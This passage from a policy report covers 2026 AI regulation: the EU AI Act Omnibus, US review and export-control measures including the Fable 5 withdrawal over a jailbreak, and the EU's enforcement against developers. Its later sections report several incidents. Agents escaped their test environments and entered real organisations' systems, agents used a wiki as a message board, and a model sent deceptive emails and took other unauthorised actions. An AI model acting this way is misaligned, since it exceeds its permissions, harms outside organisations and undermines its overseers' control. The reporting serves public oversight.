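- Companies may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.
- A company that decides its system is harmless despite being used in a high-risk area must still register it publicly, but with less information. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration.

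On staff training and registration, Parliament and the Council kept protections that the Commission had proposed to drop.

### A ban on sexual deepfakes

Legislators also used the Omnibus to respond to a scandal. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing tool to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexual images of real women and girls. The nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

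The Omnibus bans AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban by marketing a system meant for either purpose. A developer of an ordinary image generator also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The law exempts some legitimate activity, such as testing whether a model's safeguards work.

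The Council adopted the ban 175 days after 5 January, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026, 331 days after that January date. This was quick compared with the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. Legislators could act quickly largely because the Omnibus was already before Parliament when the scandal broke, so they could add a ban without waiting for a new proposal. If xAI had released its tool in August 2026, the ban would probably have had to wait for another bill.

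The lag is much longer if measured from when the risk became known. In 2019, an app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes but did not ban fake nudes. The ban took more than seven years, counting from DeepNude.

The rule came after the harm, but it may remain suitable for a long time because its text doesn't depend on a particular kind of model. The Omnibus also explains that adequate safeguards should match the state of the art, so developers will have to improve theirs as better ones appear. Authorities could already respond to the scandal under other laws, and the Commission called the images "clearly illegal" in January, long before the ban. The main gain is that the AI Office, which now supervises AI within very large platforms, can act directly against the developer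 of a chatbot like Grok.

### Why the Commission could not make these changes itself

The AI Act was meant to be easy to update. The Commission can add or remove uses on the high-risk list by delegated act, within the list's eight areas. It can also change the conditions that exempt a system in one of those areas from the high-risk duties.

The Commission must also review the high-risk list and the list of banned practices every year. It can add new uses to the high-risk list within the eight existing areas, but adding a ninth area or banning another practice requires a new law, which the Commission can only propose. It has until August 2028 to report on whether a ninth area is needed.

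None of these powers covers what legislators changed in 2026. The Omnibus lists every article under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, and the list includes neither the article on bans nor the one on starting dates. This was partly deliberate. Elected legislators can reasonably want to decide on bans themselves, since bans restrict what companies and individuals may do. They also rejected the Commission's proposal to let it choose the starting date.

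The Omnibus did not add any uses to the high-risk list or remove any. The Act's drafters had prepared for the list to become outdated, but the first amendment was needed because the EU had missed its own deadlines and users had found a harmful practice that the Act did not ban. The Omnibus gives the Commission some new powers, such as the power to limit the Act's requirements where product laws already give equal protection. These would help with overlapping rules, but another missed deadline would again require a new law.

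### Agents and the risk tiers

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making its own decisions. Agents came into wide use after negotiators had agreed on the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the Act covers them.

Some agents fit the Act's categories well. An agent sold to manage recruitment is high-risk because recruitment is on the list, whether it ranks CVs or runs the whole process. If the agent uses a systemic-risk model, the model's developer has duties too. Under the code of practice, the developer has to test how the model behaves when it has tools and a longer task, and consider whether people could lose control of it.

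General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. The same assistant might read email, book travel and compare job candidates for a small business. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider suggests elsewhere in those documents that customers could use the system that way. The Council's first redraft in 2021 took nearly the opposite approach, exempting general-purpose systems unless somebody gave them a purpose.

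The guidelines would close an obvious loophole, but difficult cases remain. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains employees on the job counts as vocational education, which is on the high-risk list. They also say a legal agent that reviews leases, normally unregulated, might become high-risk if a court used it to evaluate evidence. They cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act was not yet final then, so the figure may be lower now.

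The requirements for high-risk systems also suit agents badly. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is easy to understand for software that recognises faces or predicts loan defaults, but less clear for an agent that makes hundreds of connected decisions. When Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, the model found good suppliers but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked persuasively. Most of its steps might have passed a test even though the business lost money. The Act would not have classed the shop as high-risk, but an agent that handles benefit claims could fail in the same way.

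Human oversight raises a similar problem. The developer of a high-risk system must give its operators a way to understand, override and stop it. But an agent can send a payment or delete a file before anyone reads its plan, and a stop button won't reverse either action. The operator must assign competent staff to supervise the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues think it is unclear whether the operator must also set up the oversight measures the developer recommends.

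Their criticism of the accuracy and oversight rules is persuasive, but it doesn't mean legislators have to rewrite them. The word "appropriate" is flexible, and a good standard could define accuracy for an agent as finishing a task without breaking specified limits. Gardhouse and colleagues find that existing standards don't do this. The postponement gives the standards committee time to add such a definition, although a committee already years behind may prefer to finish what it has. Standards can't help with agents that fall outside the high-risk tier, however capable they are.

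### What 29 experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of specialists' views, gathered shortly before the Act entered into force, on whether it would last. The survey was a "policy Delphi", which runs over several rounds and is designed to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part: 22 in the first round, in April and May 2024, and 19 in the second, with 12 answering both. Most were academics, think-tank and NGO staff, or officials of the Commission and Parliament. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

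The experts rated statements on a five-point scale and could explain their answers. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and none thought it unlikely.

Respondents were much less certain about the risk-based approach. About a third thought it likely to be future-proof as general-purpose systems improved, about a quarter thought it unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale. One respondent was hopeful because the Act includes ways to change it, but noted that in the past "updates have been slow".

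In the second round, respondents were asked what would matter most for keeping the regulation up to date. Sufficient resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% of respondents calling them important and 67% of all respondents giving them the highest score. Updating the law through delegated and implementing acts ranked second, at 78%. The risk-based approach itself, at 61%, and a technology-neutral definition of AI mattered less to them. Four-fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, including standards and codes of practice.

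With 22 respondents, one person's answer moves a result by almost five percentage points, and a panel with more people from industry might have viewed self-regulation more favorably. The experts also answered before AI agents were common. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that future-proofing a law depends more on how institutions implement it than on how legislators draft it. The high-risk rules support this conclusion so far, since missing standards and authorities delayed them before anyone could test whether the tiers worked.

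### The case for the delay and against it

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year delay. The Commission publicly rejected the idea that month but proposed a delay of its own in November.

The best argument for postponement is that companies would otherwise have paid for the same compliance work twice. A medium-sized software firm would have had to design its own tests for bias and accuracy in 2026, then redo them when the standards appeared. It could not have known whether its first tests were good enough, and some countries had no authority it could ask. Large companies can hire lawyers to manage that uncertainty, but small ones might withdraw a useful product. The European Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

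The estimate covers costs to businesses and administrations but not harm to the people the duties would have protected. The Commission did no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. That reasoning is hard to accept for a change that leaves job applicants and borrowers without protections for another 16 months.

More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider digital package, which also included changes to privacy law, calling it a retreat from fundamental rights. Critics of the AI delay can add that standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them. The delay also sets a bad precedent, because it shows companies that they can benefit from preparing slowly, and industry is well represented in the committee whose lateness helped cause it. Ojanen and colleagues warn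 that the Omnibus might remove some of the enforcement tools that would keep the Act future-proof.

The EU could have kept the date and enforced the rules leniently at first, as the Commission did for companies that signed the code of practice. But that worked because the Commission is the only enforcer for general-purpose models. For most high-risk systems, authorities in 27 countries would have had to promise the same leniency, and some of those authorities did not yet exist. Companies that fell short would also still have been breaking the law.

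It would have been better to postpone only the duties that depend on technical standards. Legislators had good reason to delay the requirements on accuracy, robustness and quality management, but the Omnibus also delays until December 2027 the duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. They had much less reason to delay this duty, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking their CVs.

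## Washington acts by order and export-control letter, 2026

The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing controls on AI, but by May 2026 its officials were discussing whether to license frontier models. The EU, meanwhile, was agreeing that spring to postpone its high-risk rules.

Washington acted because AI models had suddenly become much better at hacking. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.5-Cyber on similar terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting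 with financial executives about what Mythos could mean for their industry.

Two companies were now deciding who could defend themselves first, and federal agencies had to ask them for access. On 5 May CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

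### From 90 days to 30

The draft executive order left out Hassett's idea. It only invited developers to share their models with the government, which would have had up to 90 days with each one. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the signing at the last minute. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that the order would slow the United States in its race with China, according to CNAS's line-by-line commentary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

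Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. CSIS compared it with a leaked draft and found that the main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

Developers reasonably objected to 90 days, because a company that releases a flagship model every two and a half months would have its next model ready before the government finished with the previous one. Thirty days is still slightly longer than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as suitable for testing in most cases.

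### How the order works

The main part of the order, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
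3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days of review come before the first release to outside partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer.

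Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the following year's budget.

The order bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence to develop or release a model. This protects developers less than it seems to, because another clause preserves any power that an agency has from a statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a statute to require a licence.

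Officials can change the secret threshold as soon as models improve, without asking a legislature, which gives it one advantage over the compute thresholds in state and European law. But outsiders can't check whether officials have changed it, or whether they apply it equally to every company. James Sanders, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, says evaluators often keep benchmark questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, even for dangerous capabilities.

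The order also covers only some of the danger. The benchmark measures hacking but not biological weapons. A developer that uses a powerful model internally has nothing to submit until it plans a release, and Sanders worries that this could encourage companies to keep more models in-house. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following month, during internal testing that involved an unreleased model.

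CNAS's Daniel Remler asks why the NSA should have the central role instead of CAISI, which already had testing experience and agreements with developers. Foreign governments may trust American models less if an American spy agency has examined them first.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete and on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Trump had classified the benchmark but not the framework, so many people had expected to be able to read the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

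OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August they met officials at the White House, along with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. According to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, the White House was still pressing Meta in June to join the reviews that OpenAI, Google and others already used.

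The public knows what the framework contains only through leaks. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies were told to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's staff have limited access to it. Limiting their access could provide some supervision of internal use, but only for up to 30 days and only after the company has volunteered the model.

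The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The omission may also hurt American developers of open models if customers come to prefer products that the government has reviewed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text.

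Two critics who usually disagree about regulation disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." There is a good case for hiding test questions, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who decides, how long they have and what a company can do if it disagrees.

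### Fable 5 goes offline

By August, developers also had a reason to cooperate that was not in the order, because in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days of their release.

| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone | 3 |
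| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government | 14 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide | 22 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was meant for organisations doing defensive work.

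Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

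The letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks, giving the administration's side in public, said the jailbreak gave users something close to a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to the export control as a last resort when the company refused.

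Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

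Later tests favoured Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If so, attackers could have got the same help from other models while Fable was blocked.

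The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the government has published no evidence against them, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the original and the improved safeguards extremely strong.

The administration had better reason to fear the underlying model. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without important safeguards. Nolan reports that the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. An official who received Amazon's report on 12 June could reasonably have worried that a bypass of Fable's safeguards would give users access to abilities like these. The bypass apparently didn't, but it took further testing to establish that.

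### How access returned

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the first exception on 26 June, when he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. He did not mention Fable, the version with the stronger safeguards. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model generally on 9 July.

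Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

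Legion LegalTech, which had built its service on Fable and has employees in Canada, had asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the letter was legal.

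### Is a model controlled technology?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the abandoned AI diffusion rule. The regulations let BIS, the department's export-control bureau, privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

Commerce can use this power only for items that export law covers, such as goods, software and "technology". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds that a model's weights fit best under "technology", since anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy. But Fable's weights stay on the servers that run it, and customers only send questions and receive answers. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including some of the people who had to fix the problem.

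Rozenshtein also considers whether the models' answers could themselves count as technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore need a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce did not rely on this theory. Commerce's letter named the two models but identified no controlled item that they would help to make.

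Both articles treat the diffusion rule's control on model weights as gone, although it was still formally in the regulations in June. Commerce could hardly have relied on that control, because the department had promised not to enforce it and customers never receive the weights it covered.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce needed to show that a foreign user who types a question into Fable receives an export, which is the weakest part of its case.

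Under US export law, sending technology out of the country is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, showing secret chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in Texas counts as an export to Brazil. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

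BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought BIS lacked it.

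Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can take part of a model's technology by distillation if it asks the model enough questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving that program to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as a deemed export under the regulations.

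That comparison is strong but not decisive, because distilling a model may now be much easier than reconstructing source code. Even if it is, that would justify controls on mass querying, but Commerce had acted over a jailbreak.

The letter was also much broader than one of the provisions Commerce cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian officer. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend such a broad ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Fable's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend on the technical facts the two sides disputed.

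### What process did Anthropic have a right to?

The regulations allow an "is informed" letter to take effect immediately, with no draft or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly often, especially to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it cut off every foreign national in the world.

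The 2018 statute also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and courts review them. Anthropic's best procedural argument rested on the other provision that Commerce cited, on emerging technologies. It lets Commerce impose an interim control by letter, but only on technologies that the government has identified through public notice and comment. Commerce asked for comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, years before anyone had built a model like Fable. A court would have had to decide whether that met the requirement.

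The Constitution doesn't always require a hearing before the government acts. In 1908, in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago*, the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food without one, because the owner could sue afterwards. A tool that helps strangers break into a power grid is at least as good a reason to act quickly as rotten food. But this reasoning depends on the owner having a real chance to contest the decision later. Here the statute ruled out the usual form of court review, though judges can still hear some claims, such as constitutional ones. The control ended before any court could rule on it.

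Treasury's sanctions powers would have been no easier to use. They already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the government from using them to restrict "informational materials", a term that might include a chatbot's answers.

### A fast rule that companies can read

In November BIS also acted quickly through a general rule. Export controls had limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and the Treasury helped write the text.

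An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together, they would take about a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

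Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned operations.

The rule avoids the legal problem of the June letter. BIS controls the sale or transfer of the physical chip, which it can clearly regulate, and makes the licence depend on how the buyer will use the chip. It does not claim that renting a computer is an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without abandoning it.

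The last step took only three days, which is very fast, but Chinese companies had already been able to rent the chips for four years. Commerce had also withdrawn another draft rule on chip exports in March. The new rule already applies, though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### What speed cost

The case for the June letter is that no other tool was fast enough. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, while Italy took four months to act against ChatGPT. Ordinary rulemaking would probably have taken more than a year. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Fable's hacking abilities, even a month's delay could have allowed serious damage.

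| | June letter | Framework under the order | November chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | One company | Developers that agree to | Anyone who exports or transfers the chips |
| Can the public read it? | Yes, since Bloomberg published it four days later | No, as of 10 September | Yes |
| Who could comment beforehand? | Nobody | Three developers, on a draft | Nobody, but anyone can afterwards |
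| Time to take effect | Immediate | 60 days to write; start date undisclosed | Three days after filing |

The table suggests that secrecy saved very little time. BIS put the chip rule into force within days and still published its text, threshold and deadlines. Commerce could have published the June letter, with its legal grounds, on the day it was sent, without the details of the jailbreak.

Better evidence would have taken longer to gather, but perhaps not much longer. CAISI had tested models for nearly two years, and officials could have asked it to try Amazon's technique on a few other models before cutting off hundreds of millions of users. Nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a severity scale. Its first criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing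 tools, and by Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero.

Five Democratic senators argued in a letter to the administration that if Washington can switch off an American model without warning, customers will hedge by using Chinese ones (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks price matters more, since Chinese open models are much cheaper and companies can adapt them. He agrees that Washington's unpredictability makes the problem worse, but points out that Beijing is unpredictable too.

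This unpredictability also meant that a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework, or whether to limit a release as OpenAI did, had to consider what might happen if it refused. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to make its models available for all lawful purposes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Some observers suspected the government of holding a grudge against Anthropic. There is no proof of that, but it can't be ruled out because the standard is secret.

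Developers now show their models to the government before release, which some supporters of stronger oversight may count as a success. But the arrangement depends on officials wanting to use the threat and on a legal theory that no court has tested. Early access doesn't prevent another shutdown either, since the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Commerce could send a similar letter about the next model, and the developer would again have to shut it off before disputing the letter.

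## The EU uses its enforcement powers, August to December 2026

When Anthropic had to shut off Fable in June, it argued that governments should block unsafe models only through a statutory process. The EU had enacted such a process in 2024, but the AI Office could not use it until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began. During that year the Office collected notifications from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office planned to keep these talks as its "first tool of choice" and to use formal powers where they were not enough.

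### From a question to a recall

| Article | What the Commission can do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | Nothing |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | Consulting the AI Board; also, either the answers under Article 91 fell short or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For reducing a systemic risk, an evaluation under Article 92 |
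| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

A request under the European Commission's *Article 91* must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending one, and the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the same before a demand for access. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk in a dialogue held before an order, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

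Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer straight away to meet its duties on documentation and copyright, but that clause leaves out the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could withdraw a model more easily than it could order the developer to reduce a systemic risk. In practice, EU law requires any order to be proportionate, and few officials would recall a model they had never tested.

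The European Commission can fine a developer without first issuing an order. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine if the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, ignored a request, gave a misleading answer, refused access to a model or disregarded an order. The article caps the fine at 3% of turnover for all of these, although Christoph gives the cap for ignoring a request as 1%. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

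### How long an order takes

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Evaluators can get any access that the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights and the servers that host it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs so the company can't see which tests the evaluators ran. The developer must give access by a date the Commission sets for each case.

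Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the evidence. The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case, but it must impose any fine within five years of the end of the conduct. Every formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court.

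The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it may enforce the AI Act. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and Christoph points out that the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At the recent rate, one company could release nine or ten flagship models in that time.

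In an emergency the Commission can act much faster, because the regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the Act's own articles on these powers do not mention interim measures. Still, anyone can read the conditions in advance, which was not possible with the American letter in June.

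### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complex than the title suggested. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then, but now it expected companies to have their documentation ready.

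Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests in an interview that week, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security:

- how they protect a model and its hardware, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside;
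- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Office also sent questions about copyright compliance to more than 30 companies that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. News reports usually give 30 as the total number of recipients, so most of the August requests were probably about copyright and transparency, and comparatively few about dangerous models.

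The Commission did not name the companies that received requests. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Patrick Cornelißen, a German technology writer, likewise reported that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic talked to the Office regularly, so they may not have been among the first to receive a request.

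Both had received requests by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October about the security questions, which included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

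On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). When the report appeared, no order, fine or compulsory evaluation had become public.

### Agents outside their test environments

The question about breaking out came from incidents that summer. Developers test how well their agents can hack, and several times in 2026 the agents reached real organisations' systems without permission.

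| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Report to the Commission | Commission's public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a registry of software packages | May | 11 September | None | By 21 September, confirmed that OpenAI had filed no report |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | July | Before it became public | 31 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Undisclosed, but before August | 30 July | Before it became public | 31 July |
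| OpenAI agents use an Austrian wiki as a message board | Undisclosed | 5 September | Date undisclosed | 7 September, confirmed that it had a report |

Google announced a similar incident on 18 September. During a security test, a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing passwords. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model mistook these systems for part of the test.

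The Commission's tone hardened between July and September. On 31 July, an official said only that the Commission would see whether it had to follow up "more formally" (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 11 September, the spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Recalling a model that runs on its developer's servers would mean switching it off for European customers.

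Regnier would not say when OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's managers reportedly knew of this one weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

A fine over the July incidents would be harder to justify because they happened when the duties already applied but the Commission's enforcement powers did not. The Commission had also promised leniency in that first year to signatories of the code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, if they acted in good faith. A case about their answers since August, or about how they contain their models now, would be stronger.

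### A break-in that injures nobody

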